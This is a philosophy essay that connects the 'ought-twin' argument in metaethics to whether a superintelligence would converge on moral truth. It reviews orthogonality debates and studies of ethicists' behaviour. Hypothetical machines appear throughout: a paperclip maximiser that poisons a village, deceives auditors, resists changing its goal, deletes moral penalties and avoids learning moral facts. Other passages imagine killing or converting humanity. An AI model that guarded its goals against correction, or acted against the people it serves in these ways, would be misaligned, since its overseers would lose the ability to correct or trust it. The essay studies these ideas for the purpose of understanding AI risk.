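1. All things considered, she ought to push him.
2. There is another standard, ought-twin, which is much like ought but yields the opposite verdict here. She ought-twin not to push him.
3. She can know both of these facts.
4. Knowing both, she can still wonder whether to do what she ought to do or what she ought-twin to do.

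Conclusion: knowing what she ought to do does not settle what to do.

Readers who think she ought not to push him can swap the two verdicts. Clarke-Doane accepts that she ought to follow ought, but points out that she also ought-twin to follow ought-twin. Telling her that pushing is rational, or that she has most reason to push, doesn't settle the matter either, because it is rational-twin not to push and she has most reason-twin not to. Like the Tortoise, she can accept any number of further facts without settling whether to push him.

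The fourth step is about someone who knows both facts, while the conclusion is about someone who knows only the first. In *Objectivity and Evaluation*, Clarke-Doane connects them with a law of logic: whatever follows from one premise still follows if we add another. So if knowing that she ought to push him settled what to do, learning about ought-twin could not reopen the question. He grants that the law doesn't strictly apply, since "push him" is not a proposition. The law also often fails outside logic. Knowing that the sea is warm may settle whether a holidaymaker goes swimming, until she learns that there are sharks. But an all-things-considered "ought" already takes facts like the sharks into account, so this objection doesn't help realists much. They do better to dispute the fourth step and say that someone who fully grasps that she ought to push the man has no question left about what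 to do.

### The contrast with geometry

Euclid's parallel postulate says that if two straight lines cross a third, and the interior angles on one side add up to less than 180 degrees, the two lines will meet on that side. In Euclidean geometry they do, but in hyperbolic geometry they may not. Someone who learns this can still ask which kind of line she had in mind, or which geometry fits physical space, but she has no question left about pure geometry. Clarke-Doane takes a similar view, which he calls pluralism, of much of the rest of mathematics, though geometry alone is enough for his contrast with ethics.

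Two people who disagree about the parallel postulate can end their dispute by agreeing that one of them will talk about Euclidean lines and the other about hyperbolic ones. The bystander can't settle whether to push the man in this way. She can say that she ought to push him and ought-twin not to, but the tram is still coming and she will either push him or not. Clarke-Doane explains the difference by saying that people can accept as many theories as they like but can only do one thing.

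Ramon Das objects that the contrast is false, since pluralism about geometry also leaves a practical question open. A surveyor still has to decide which geometry to use. Clarke-Doane, in *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation*, replies that nobody expected geometry to settle what to do, whereas people work out what they ought to do in order to act. He concedes quite a lot here, because if both are right, moral facts leave open what to do with them, just as geometrical facts do, and moral truths resemble theorems more closely than many realists would like.

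### Moral Twin Earth

The twin standards come from a thought experiment that Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons published in the early 1990s. On Earth, people's use of the word "good" tracks the properties described by some consequentialist theory, on which only outcomes matter. On Moral Twin Earth, people also use "good" to praise and to guide action, in much the same way, but their use tracks those described by a theory of duties. Some realists think a moral word refers to whatever property its use tracks. On that view, an Earthling who calls pushing the man good and a Twin Earthling who denies it are talking about different things, so they don't disagree. Horgan and Timmons think the two plainly do disagree, and conclude that these realists are wrong about what moral words mean.

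Clarke-Doane's argument doesn't depend on what words mean. Even if "ought" referred to the same property on both planets, the bystander could still wonder whether to act on that property or its twin. An expert who knew everything about meaning could tell her which property her word refers to, but that is a fact about the word and doesn't settle which property to act on. He also thinks the argument applies to non-naturalists. By Scanlon's test for domains, for example, claims about ought-twin seem to qualify as true just as easily as claims about ought.

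Clarke-Doane quotes an example from Eklund in which a powerful group introduces the word "right" for whatever it suits the group to have everyone else do. There would then be objective facts about which acts are "right", and the rest of society could know them perfectly, but that would hardly be a reason to be guided by them.

Two communities could therefore know every fact about both standards and still work against each other, one pushing the man and the other holding him back. Clarke-Doane thinks that knowing the twin facts and acting on them would be as bad, for practical purposes, as having false moral beliefs. A superintelligence that followed ought-twin could likewise do things that we rightly call terrible without being mistaken about anything.

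### Why this is not the point about motivation

Schueler at the kerb knew what he ought to do and was not moved to do it. The bystander, by contrast, has not decided which standard to act on, though she may be brave, conscientious and ready to act as soon as she decides.

Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, points out that people can be motivated to do something without having settled on doing it. A man who has decided not to smoke may still want a cigarette badly enough to light one. So even if internalists are right that judging an act right brings some motive to do it, that motive doesn't settle whether to do it.

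In *The Normative Pluriverse*, Eklund (2020) doubts that Clarke-Doane has got beyond externalism. If a person completes her deliberation when she forms a motive, externalists already say that moral knowledge may not complete it. If she completes it when she draws her last conclusion, "I ought to push him" may well be that conclusion, whether or not ought-twin exists. Clarke-Doane could say that she completes it by making a decision, but Eklund points out that externalists also distinguish decisions from beliefs about what one ought to do.

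Eklund is right that the two views overlap, but the convergence argument has to address them separately. A developer might answer the externalist by building a machine that reliably does whatever it concludes it ought to do. Clarke-Doane would then ask why it has that disposition rather than one to do whatever it concludes it ought-twin to do. Enkrasia also has a twin, and a machine that met the twin requirement would be just as consistent and just as good at carrying out its conclusions.

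### Whether one of the standards is privileged

Some realists hope to use metaphysics to choose between ought and ought-twin. Some properties, such as being gold, mark real divisions in the world, while others, such as being either gold or bought on a Tuesday, do not. Perhaps ought is more natural in this sense than ought-twin, and the bystander should follow ought for that reason.

Clarke-Doane answers with a dilemma. If calling a property natural doesn't imply that anyone should act on it, its naturalness is irrelevant. Eklund gives the example of two communities that use "tasty" for slightly different foods. If one community's word picked out food containing a particular chemical element, and so a more natural property, nobody would conclude that its members had better taste. But if calling a property natural does imply that people should act on it, then ought-twin is natural-twin, and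 the bystander can wonder whether being natural or being natural-twin matters.

Realists could instead deny that ought has a twin, as Sarah McGrath suggests in a 2025 paper on the book. Some philosophers think that consciousness has no near neighbours, so that nothing could be conscious without being conscious-twin, and perhaps ought is like that. Clarke-Doane replies that his argument survives even if there could be no twins, because we can still ask whether to consult moral properties at all. To decide whether to rescue a drowning child, a passer-by needs to know that he is drowning, that she can reach him, and that he will die if she doesn't. She doesn't need to check that rescuing him would be good. Williams said that someone in a similar position who stopped to consult morality would have "one thought too many".

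McGrath is willing to accept that people deliberate this way, going straight from the underlying reasons to a decision. Moral theories could then explain what makes something the thing to do, much as linguists describe the rules of grammar without meaning to tell anyone how to talk. Clarke-Doane objects that this would make ethics no more practical than psychology.

That may not trouble McGrath, and it shouldn't trouble realists who think that moral truths are about what is worth caring about. It is more awkward for the convergence argument. If the passer-by can decide to save the child without any moral knowledge, then the difference between her and the paperclip machine is that she cares about the child.

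### Whether accepting an "ought" is already deciding

The most direct reply is that the bystander has only one question, because asking whether to push the man is the same as asking whether she ought to. Gibbard makes this look plausible with an example. Suppose a friend told you that she had figured out what she ought to do, and had also figured out what to do. It would be hard to tell what distinction she was making, at least if she meant what she ought to do all things considered.

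Gibbard, an expressivist, holds that to conclude that one ought to do something is roughly to plan to do it, so he can easily treat what one ought to do and what to do as the same question. Clarke-Doane thinks the only people who avoid his argument are those who identify the two questions and treat the question of what to do as the more basic one.

He poses another dilemma for realists who treat the question of what one ought to do and the question of what to do as the same. They say that knowing what one ought to do settles what to do. If this claim reports a factual relation called settling, there is also a relation called settling-twin, and the bystander can ask whether to settle the matter or settle-twin it. If the claim instead expresses a commitment, then that commitment, rather than knowledge, closes the question.

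The first half of this dilemma is not very convincing. Water quenches thirst, and inventing a relation called quenching-twin would not make anyone thirsty again. Likewise, if knowing that she ought to push the man ended the bystander's deliberation, it would do so whatever other relations there were, but whether that knowledge does end her deliberation is the point in dispute.

Berry, in her *Morality and Mathematics Book Review*, suggests that knowing what one ought to do might settle what to do, because nobody competent with the word "ought" can accept that she ought to do something and, weakness of will aside, not intend to do it. Learning how the Twin Earthlings decide such things could make the bystander think again. But Berry says the bystander would then be reconsidering whether she ought to push the man, not whether to do what she ought.

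This fits the way people talk. To see how much it helps realists, suppose the bystander has neutral names for the two standards and knows that M requires pushing the man and N forbids it. On Berry's account, she still has to work out whether she ought to do what M requires, and she can't accept that she ought to without coming to intend it. A very intelligent machine could presumably discover exactly which acts M and N require. Whether it would accept that it ought to do what M requires depends partly on whether it would form the intention to do it, and skill at prediction does not obviously produce that intention.

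McGrath also objects that some facts plainly do settle questions of this sort, since anyone who knows what will happen has settled what to expect. Clarke-Doane replies that the fact that it will rain doesn't imply that anyone ought to expect rain, and he extends the point to logic. In the logic LP, a sentence can be both true and false. If *p* is both and *q* is only false, then *p* and "if *p* then *q*" both count as true, but *q* does not. Modus ponens therefore fails in LP, and someone who knows what follows in each logic can still wonder which to reason with.

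McGrath's example seems right about belief. Somebody who knows that it will rain already expects rain, because knowing and expecting are both ways of taking something to be true. But knowing that one ought to push a man is not obviously a way of intending to push him, and unless Berry is right, the example doesn't carry over to action.

### Rival concepts with the same role

Eklund thinks Clarke-Doane has not said enough about which standards count as rivals. He defines ought-plus as a standard that agrees with ought except that it never requires helping someone across the street on a Thursday. If Schueler met Mrs Ganderhoot on a Thursday, he ought to help her across, but it is not true that he ought-plus to. This difference would trouble nobody. Realists can say that they care about what they ought to do, and that ought-twin is as irrelevant as ought-plus.

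Eklund's own version of the problem is harder to dismiss. He imagines a community called Alternative, whose language is much like English. Its members use "ought" in deliberation as English speakers do, but their word is true of different acts. Eklund calls a concept's place in deliberation its normative role. If the two concepts have the same role, it seems dogmatic to insist on ours. Ought-plus is a threat only if some possible word could both have that role and refer to ought-plus.

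There now seems to be a question about whose concept to use, but Eklund can't find a way to ask it. We may find that we ought to use ours, while the members of Alternative may find that they ought-twin to use theirs. Asking in purely descriptive terms changes the subject. McPherson and Plunkett (2025), in *After Metaethics*, describe a branch of normative theory that assesses normative concepts against possible alternatives, and anyone doing this work has to use some normative concept.

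Eklund mentions one way out, which is that a concept's role might determine what it refers to. It would then be impossible for two concepts to have the same role but be true of different acts. A machine that had a concept with the same role as ours would be thinking about the same property as we are. But this would not show that a machine needs such a concept to be intelligent.

Eklund also asks why Clarke-Doane should exempt the question of what to do from the treatment he gives every other question. Perhaps pushing the man is what to do, and not pushing him is what to do-twin. Eklund thinks the exemption makes sense only if answering the question amounts to deciding, since a decision leaves no room for a rival answer. In that case, the bystander must give one answer because she can only do one thing, but it doesn't follow that any answer is correct.

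### If the moral truth were outrageous

Risberg (2023), in *Ethics and the Question of What to Do*, reaches a conclusion like Clarke-Doane's without using twin concepts, which some philosophers find unintelligible. He starts from more familiar conflicts, such as when morality requires a woman to sacrifice herself for others while prudence requires her to look after herself. If she asks which "ought" she ought to act on, telling her that she morally ought to be moral and prudentially ought to be prudent doesn't help. Many philosophers say she wants to know what she ought to do all things considered.

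To test this, Risberg supposes that a very strict theory is true, on which lying is always wrong, whatever the consequences. Someone who can prevent great suffering by lying knows that, all things considered, she ought to tell the truth. She might tell the truth, decide to do what she knows she ought not to do, or remain undecided. Risberg thinks all three reactions make sense, and that remaining undecided would not if knowing what she ought to do settled what to do.

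Risberg concludes that the deliberative question, the question of what to do, is not about any truth. People answer it by forming an intention, whereas they answer the question of what they ought to do by forming a belief. This view keeps Gibbard's account of deciding but drops his account of moral judgement, so Risberg can allow that moral beliefs are true or false, and even that moral truths are as objective as realists say.

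Berry could reply that the woman who decides to lie has not accepted that she ought to tell the truth and is only supposing it. This is a fair worry, because it is hard to imagine really believing that great suffering counts for nothing. Risberg needs only that someone could believe this and remain undecided about what to do, but readers who share Berry's view of the word "ought" will deny that this is possible.

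Risberg thinks that neither enkrasia nor ordinary internalism would settle what to do. Even if it is irrational not to intend what one believes one ought to do, the woman can still ask whether to be rational. Even if her belief necessarily gives her a motive, she can ask whether to act on it. Only a form of internalism on which that motive is overriding would settle the question, and Risberg is happy to assume that this form is false.

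He still has to explain why people so often ask what they ought to do when deciding what to do. He suggests that they may not have noticed that the two questions differ, and that they are sometimes just curious about what they ought to do. He also borrows the externalists' point that most people want to do the right thing, so once they know what it is, they rarely need to ask whether to do it. The paperclip machine would not hesitate between ought and ought-twin either, because its goal already settles what it will do.

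## The premise about motivation that the argument about AI needs

The convergence argument relies on two claims about motivation. Premise 4 is that whoever knows the moral truths acquires some motive to act on them, and premise 5 is that this motive outweighs the agent's other goals and lasts. Premise 4 requires a motivational link, something that gives an agent a motive to do what it believes is right. Writers on AI have proposed several such links.

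### Bostrom's missing faculty

The simplest proposal is that moral truths motivate anyone who really understands them. In his 2012 paper, Bostrom grants for the sake of argument that any fully rational agent would comprehend the moral facts, and that anyone who fully comprehended them would be motivated to act on them. Even so, he says, a machine could plan flawlessly but lack some faculty that full rationality or full comprehension requires. Similarly, a physicist deaf from birth could calculate every frequency in a song without knowing why it makes people cry.

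This defence denies premise 3 rather than premise 4, since the machine would not know the moral truths in the way that motivates. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), Danaher adds that intelligence in Bostrom's sense means getting what one wants, which may not require true beliefs about everything. He compares this to Alvin Plantinga's argument that natural selection favours beliefs that help animals survive, whether or not they are true. Many philosophers reject Plantinga's argument, and Danaher expects developers to want AI systems with true beliefs. But Bostrom only needs it to be possible for a very intelligent machine to lack true beliefs about ethics.

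Someone who thinks that moral truths motivate can reply that the words "more or less" in Bostrom's orthogonality thesis would have to cover a great many exceptions. A machine whose goal affects people has to predict what they will do, which depends partly on morality. The machine would therefore have to learn the moral truths, and they would then motivate it. On this view, a superintelligence could have a harmful goal only if it didn't need to predict people, perhaps because they wouldn't notice its plans until too late or because it was too powerful for their resistance to matter.

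The argument is weak where it moves from predicting people to knowing moral truths, because what people do depends on what they believe is right. A visitor who knows that the pebble-sorters disapprove of a heap of 91 can predict that they will scatter it, even if she doesn't disapprove of it herself. The paperclip machine could likewise predict the villagers' outrage from their belief that poisoning is wrong. Even if they believe this because it is wrong, as a realist might say, the machine can use their belief without knowing where it came from.

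### Every possible mind, or the minds people are likely to build

If premise 4 is about every possible mind, a single possible exception refutes it. Armstrong argues in *General Purpose Intelligence* that if some goal were incompatible with high intelligence, no training method could ever produce a capable system with that goal. A society with a million years and enormous resources would fail to design one, even if a powerful being threatened to destroy everyone unless they succeeded. The society also couldn't pursue the goal effectively itself, however much it wanted to. Armstrong thinks this last claim contradicts everything we know about human nature.

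Armstrong sets aside the literature on moral realism because philosophers disagree about what realism means and no experiment can currently settle the matter. A realist could therefore object that he has not answered the case for self-motivating truths. But anyone who makes that case has to accept the consequences he lists, and it is hard to see how moral truth would make every one of those engineers fail.

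A defender of the convergence argument can retreat to a claim about the minds people are likely to build. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström distinguish a strong and a weak version of the thesis. On the strong version, more or less any goal can go with more or less any level of intelligence, whatever the environment. On the weak version, each such pair is possible in some environment. The defender could accept the weak version and still hope that a superintelligence in our own environment would care about morality. To support that hope, she would need evidence about how people will actually build such a machine, as well as arguments about concepts.

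Here are the main candidates for the link and what their defenders have to show.

| Candidate link | What its defenders have to show |
|---|---|
| Simple internalism | An indifferent machine is impossible, and we are not merely declining to call its beliefs moral judgements |
| Conditional internalism | A superintelligence would meet the condition |
| Learning that combines morality with everything else | A system cannot learn enough about the world without coming to care about what is right |
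| Reconsidering goals | A machine would assess its final goal by some standard other than that goal |
| Mathematical insight | A mind that can discover theorems can discover moral truths, and would pursue them |
| Design | Developers can give a machine the final goal of doing what is right |

### Internalism

Häggström's argument combines moral realism, internalism and the denial of moral scepticism. *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2019) presents moral realism as one of four challenges to Bostrom's theory and calls the criticisms "far from conclusive". Häggström does not believe that machines will become good in this way. In a later paper he calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and says he is sceptical about it.

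In the later paper he also strengthens the internalism, so that knowing what is right has to compel any sufficiently intelligent agent to act accordingly, not just give it some inclination to. This closes the gap at premise 5, but only by requiring the overriding kind of internalism that contemporary philosophers reject.

Dung replies to the version of internalism on which a sincere moral judgement brings some motivation. To make his task harder, he assumes that this version is true without further conditions. He then argues that internalism is a claim about when we may say that someone has made a moral judgement, not a prediction about what such judgements cause. Internalists can accept that a professor of moral philosophy might understand the subject brilliantly, give excellent advice and feel no inclination to follow it. They deny only that she sincerely judges that she ought to follow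 it. Dung imagines a superintelligence that announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips without hesitating. Internalism implies that it wasn't making a genuine moral judgement, which Dung says "is not comforting".

This applies Tresan's point about planets to machines. An internalist who thinks moral judgements produce motivation because of what they are about can fairly object that his claim is about more than how to use a word. On McDowell's view, for example, the professor fails to see something. The question is then whether great intelligence would enable a machine to see it, and Bostrom suggests that a highly intelligent machine could still lack the faculty required.

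Dung grants that the assumptions are popular. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, summarises the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. Dung reports that 65.35 per cent of the metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 25.88 per cent anti-realism, while 41.18 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism and 44.80 per cent externalism. On both questions, the rest gave other answers. Support for internalism was almost the same among all respondents, at 41.01 per cent according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*.

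In the survey, 65.35 per cent of metaethicists accept realism and 41.18 per cent accept internalism. The share who accept both could be anywhere from about 6.5 per cent, since the two figures add up to 106.53, to about 41 per cent, if every internalist is a realist. It would be about 27 per cent if holding one view made no difference to the chance of holding the other. Dung thinks that realists are clearly more likely to be externalists, so the true figure is probably below 27 per cent. The survey question mentioned only "internalism or externalism", so some of the 41 per cent may accept only a conditional version of internalism.

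If the premise is only that moral judgments motivate agents who meet some condition, the convergence argument needs a superintelligence to meet that condition. A superintelligence would certainly meet a weak condition, such as being able to plan, but so would a burglar who agrees that burglary is wrong and doesn't care. A condition strong enough to exclude the burglar, such as being moved by what one judges one has reason to do, may also exclude the superintelligence.

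### Whether a system can learn everything except morality

Dung discusses a more empirical proposal that Peter Railton made in 2020. Railton suggested that learning to respond to the ethically relevant features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. His evidence included the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, developers could not easily remove a machine's responsiveness to ethics without seriously damaging its general ability to solve problems. He claimed only that morality could come with high general intelligence by default, not that a superintelligence must be moral.

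Dung answers with his distinction between knowing moral truths and being motivated by them. This is a good reply if "responding" to someone's pain means noticing it and working out what one ought to do. But Railton may also mean being moved by it, as people usually are. Then Dung can't answer him just by distinguishing knowledge from goals, because Railton's hypothesis would be that a system acquires the two together.

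The evidence about psychopaths gives this hypothesis only modest support. Whatever disturbs their emotions may also disturb their learning, without either depending on the other. And even if human brains have to develop the two together, other learning systems may not have to.

Dung offers some evidence on the other side from reinforcement learning, in which developers give a system a numerical reward for some outcomes and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. He says developers can train a system to optimise more or less any reward function extremely well, provided that rewards aren't too rare. Some systems trained to play video games have learned to collect rewards in ways that have nothing to do with playing well, such as moving in circles indefinitely, and their skill did not lead them to a more sensible goal.

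But playing a video game takes far less ability than running a factory or deceiving an auditor. Dung leaves open whether developers could train a system to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks whatever reward function they used. If they couldn't, general ability would put some limits on a system's goals. Those limits might still have little to do with morality. For example, a system might need curiosity to learn enough, but a curious system could still want to poison people.

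Heylighen also denies that knowledge and values are separable, and for that reason considers the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. But on his account of language models, a system that learned from the writings of people with terrible values should pick up those values with everything else. Railton's proposal gives some reason to expect that such a system would become responsive to what really matters, or else turn out less intelligent. Only Railton's proposal would support the view that superintelligence leads to the moral truth.

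### Whether a machine would reconsider its goal

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that a superintelligence could ask whether its goals are worth pursuing, as most people can. They think the usual argument for danger from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that humans could not control the machine relies on general intelligence, like a person's but greater. The claim that intelligence can go with any goal relies on instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goal the machine already has. They think a machine with only instrumental intelligence would struggle to see beyond its task, while one with general intelligence could question the task.

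Müller and Cannon imagine an extremely capable Go program. People who worry about AI suppose that it might think of bribing its opponent, or of killing all humans to improve its chances of winning. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that the program could have these thoughts but not the thought that keeping a promise is better than breaking one.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence could think about all these things. He thinks it might sometimes reflect on its final goal but would rarely change it. Suppose something prompts the paperclip machine to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a criterion for "better", and since it has not yet changed its goal, that criterion will be which goal would lead to more paperclips. The winner will almost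 always be the goal it already has.

One of Müller and Cannon's own examples fits this account. An adult playing chess with a young child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. She reconsiders her goal of winning by the standard of something else she cares about, the child's happiness. A machine that cared only about winning would have no such standard.

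People do sometimes seem to change even their deepest goals. Dung suggests that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. That probably doesn't cover everything people want for its own sake, since the student on the dairy farm came to care about cows. He also suggests, more plausibly, that humans and AI systems are very different, so goals might be independent of intelligence in one and not the other. Häggström thinks people change their goals partly because they don't know clearly what they want. He compares the machine's dedication to that of a heroin addict who robs his mother. The comparison is odd because many addicts wish they didn't want heroin, and the machine has no such wish.

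Häggström also admits that his argument is partly circular. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why the machine couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been simply to maximise paperclips. This answer assumes that a mind can have such a stable final goal, which the Moral Realism Tall Order would rule out. So his argument shows how an indifferent machine would reason, but someone who thinks no intelligent machine could be indifferent will reject its premise.

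Müller and Cannon do not establish that, however. They consider the possibility that a machine might see that its goals are wrong but lack the motivation to change them, and they raise three questions about it. One is whether moral insight is possible without moral motivation, which is the dispute over premise 4. The other two concern a superintelligence with no motivation at all, which does not describe the paperclip machine, because it has plenty of non-moral motivation.

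### From theorems to moral truths

Another defence of the convergence argument compares moral truths to mathematical ones. A machine capable of taking over the world would have to know calculus, and it would also know other necessary truths, such as that there are no married bachelors. Nobody discovers these truths by observing causes and effects, so if the machine can find them, it should be able to find moral truths too. It would see that suffering is bad and that paperclips don't matter, and because it is rational, it would act accordingly.

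Even as a defence of premise 3, this leaves out a difference between mathematics and morality. The machine needs calculus to build factories, and its mistakes in arithmetic are likely to show up. If it believes that 91 is prime, it will be surprised when it divides 91 by 7. A false moral view may be coherent, like Caligula's, and never lead to such a surprise. Better reasoning removes contradictions, but there may be many coherent moral views, and the machine's starting point may determine which one it reaches.

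Mathematics doesn't support the last step, from seeing that suffering is bad to acting accordingly. People who take this step often appeal to Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays, and say that a fully rational person would cure himself of this attitude. As we saw, that is plausible only if being rational includes being moved by reasons, and a machine can know calculus without being rational in that sense.

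A machine might master moral philosophy, perhaps to deceive humans more effectively, and never use it to question its own goal. Some people find this incredible, but a fraudster may study accountancy more closely than any honest clerk. He knows which entries are false and uses this knowledge to hide them.

### A goal that designers supply

Moral discoveries would guide a machine that already wanted to do whatever is right. In his answer to Lindenfors, Häggström describes such a machine, whose goal would be to make paperclips until it found a goal that was worthier by some measure, and then to pursue that goal instead. This machine would resemble Alice when she wants to do whatever is best. Bostrom's examples of agents that might deliberately change their own goals include one whose final goal is to become the kind of agent that is motivated by compassion.

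In the paperclip calculation, this amounts to giving the machine a large penalty for wrongdoing from the start. Moral knowledge then changes what the machine does, but only because its designers made it care about avoiding wrongdoing. Its intelligence only helps it find out what its goal requires. So this case does not support the convergence argument, which was supposed to show that a superintelligence would act well whatever its designers had wanted.

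The designers also have to succeed. Bostrom stresses that his thesis implies that high intelligence can be combined with a goal that respects humans, but not that this is easy to do. "Do what is right" is harder to specify than "make paperclips", and a machine could end up pursuing whatever its trainers tended to approve of. It could then learn a lot about what they approve of but act on very little of what it learned about right and wrong.

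Even if the designers succeed in building a machine that does what is right, they may be surprised by what that is and dislike the result. Häggström recalls a possibility from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If the true morality were hedonistic utilitarianism, on which only pleasure and suffering count, a machine that followed it would have strong reason to turn as much matter as possible into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are presumably not the best arrangement for this, so the machine would kill us all. As a compromise, Bostrom suggested that the machine might leave the Milky Way to humanity and convert the rest of the accessible universe.

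### Agreeing about what is right and wanting to do it

In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill call agreement about ethics accurate if people reach the correct view, and motivational if the view also moves them to promote what is good. When this distinction is applied to a machine, the first three premises concern accuracy, and premises 4 and 5 concern motivation.

They think realism makes accurate agreement more likely but may make motivation harder. If moral truths don't depend on what anyone wants, most people may find the correct view weird or even alien, and may not want to act on it once they learn it. In one of their examples, someone buying her partner a birthday present suspects that she would spend the money differently after years of ethical reflection, but she might well buy the present anyway.

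Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that internalism doesn't remove this difficulty. If moral beliefs necessarily motivate, people who like their lives as they are have a reason not to acquire such beliefs. This may be why some of us avoid lectures about how much we ought to give to charity.

The same holds for the paperclip machine. Suppose it suspects that plan A is wrong, and that learning this for certain would lower plan A's value to it by 150 paperclips. It would then choose plan B and make 900 paperclips instead of 1,000. Since it now cares only about paperclips, it would give up as many as 100 of them to avoid finding out. So the more confident we are that moral knowledge motivates, the less confident we should be that a machine with other goals would seek it. It might still learn the truth by accident, or before it realized that the knowledge would change its choice.

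### Strength and persistence

Premise 5 requires the new motive to outweigh the old goal. Danaher expects a staunch realist to say that moral beliefs are likely to be overwhelming, so that anyone who acquired them would act on them whatever else she wanted. This needs an argument, because a person can recognise that something is very important without being strongly moved by it. For example, a delayed train may upset people more than a famine, though few of them doubt that the famine matters more.

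A weak motive could sometimes prevail for another reason. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss the idea that people satisfy their selfish wishes fairly quickly as they get richer, while they can always do more good. Suppose someone at first values spending on herself much more than giving, but prefers giving once she has spent 100 units of wealth on herself. If she has 100 units she gives nothing, and if she has 10,000 she gives 9,900. A moral motive that makes no difference to a poor agent could therefore determine how a rich one uses nearly all her wealth.

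This doesn't work for the paperclip machine, because it values the millionth paperclip as much as the first. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that it works reliably for people either, since someone may want more and more galaxies for their own sake. They estimate that billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that return.

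The moral motive also has to last. An agent has an instrumental reason to keep whatever final goals it has now, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. This is usually given as a reason to expect the paperclip machine to resist becoming moral, but if the machine has somehow acquired a strong moral motive, it has a reason to protect that too. With a penalty of 150, the machine prefers plan B. If it deleted the penalty, it would later choose plan A, which it now ranks as worse, so it will keep the penalty.

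A weak motive is less likely to last. With a penalty of 50, the machine chooses A whether or not it keeps the penalty. Bostrom notes that an agent may discard part of its goals if storing that part takes more resources than it is worth, and a penalty that hardly ever changes a decision is a good candidate for removal. The machine might also regard a new moral impulse as interference with its goals, as a smoker who wants to quit regards his craving. It would then have a reason to remove even a strong impulse.

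Agents may also have reasons to change their goals because of what others will do. In an example of Häggström's, a more powerful AI kidnaps the paperclip machine and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the machine refuses, the kidnapper will destroy it and every paperclip the kidnapper can find. If it obeys, the kidnapper will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. Obeying yields more paperclips, so the machine changes its goal. In an example of Bostrom's, an agent adopts the final goal of keeping its promises, and lets others verify this, so that they will make deals with it.

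These changes could make a machine better, but moral truth plays no part in them. A machine that loved ecosystems would just as readily switch its goal to paperclips if its kidnapper wanted paperclips and offered a large enough forest in return. The goal a machine ends up with depends on who has power over whom. Häggström, following a suggestion of Armstrong's, pictures a machine's goal as a point that may move over time and eventually settle. Under the orthogonality thesis, it could settle almost anywhere, and under the Moral Realism Tall Order, only at the goal that morality prescribes. There may also be a moderate number of places where it could settle, in which case developers would need to find out which were good and start the machine near one.

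### Putting the premises together

The convergence argument needs all five premises, so doubts about each of them add up. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that someone gives premise 1 a probability of 0.8, and then gives each later premise a probability of 0.8 on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The probability that all five are true is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

She finds each step likely, but she should think the argument is about twice as likely to fail somewhere as to succeed. For all five steps to be more likely true than not, she would have to give each a probability of about 0.87 or more.

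The assumption about the earlier premises matters because the premises affect one another. Someone who accepted premise 3 because she was sure a superintelligence would study everything might reconsider it if she accepted that studying ethics would change what the machine wants. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and there is no reason to expect them to be equal. If someone gave the first three premises 0.95 each and the two about motivation 0.3 each, their product would be about 0.08.

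Häggström is uncertain whether the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, and concludes that if there is some chance it is, the risk from superintelligence is lower but not zero. Danaher is inclined to accept some version of the claim that moral beliefs motivate, but still recommends proceeding as if the orthogonality thesis were true, because so much depends on it.

The probability that this argument's premises are all true is 0.33. The probability that a superintelligence would act well could be higher, because developers might succeed in training it to have good goals, and it would then act well even if it never discovered a moral truth.

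## People and AI systems that judge an act wrong and do it

Philosophers have imagined a burglar who agrees that burglary is wrong, and a machine that poisons a village for the sake of paperclips. Researchers have also studied real professors, students, prisoners, patients and AI systems who may act against their moral judgements. Most of their findings bear on premise 5, since someone who does what she judges wrong may still feel some reluctance. Evidence against premise 4 would have to come from a person or machine with no moral motive at all. That is hard to establish, because a motive that is always outweighed has little visible effect on behaviour.

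### Professors of ethics

If skill in moral reasoning improved people's conduct, professional ethicists should behave better than their colleagues. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, review their tests of this. They compared ethicists with other philosophers, and sometimes with professors in other fields, on 18 measures. They checked which philosophy books were missing from university libraries, sent professors emails that seemed to come from undergraduates, looked up voting records, and noted who talked during lectures or let the door slam at conferences. The table gives the percentage who fell short on each of six measures.

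| Falling short | Ethicists | Other philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Library books missing or over a year overdue | 8.5 | 5.7 |
| No reply to a student's email | 38.3 | 40.8 |
| Conference fee unpaid | 25.8 | 24.4 |
| Ate a mammal at the last evening meal | 37.3 | 33.3 |
| Reported giving under 3 per cent of income to charity | 33.7 | 57.9 |
| Ignored a survey although a reply would earn a charity $10 | 41.2 | 32.6 |

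Schwitzgebel and Rust then merged nearly all their data, 8,477 observations of ethicists and 9,568 of other philosophers. Ethicists fell short of the norms 20.8 per cent of the time and the other philosophers 21.1 per cent. The data are a jumble, as they admit, and some of the norms are controversial, but there are enough observations to make a big overall difference on these measures unlikely.

Ethicists were much more likely than other philosophers to report giving at least 3 per cent of their income to charity. But an offer to give a charity $10 for each returned survey did not change their response rate, which was 59 per cent with or without it, while it raised the other philosophers' rate from 59 to 67 per cent. Ethicists may give more, or they may only be more inclined to say they do.

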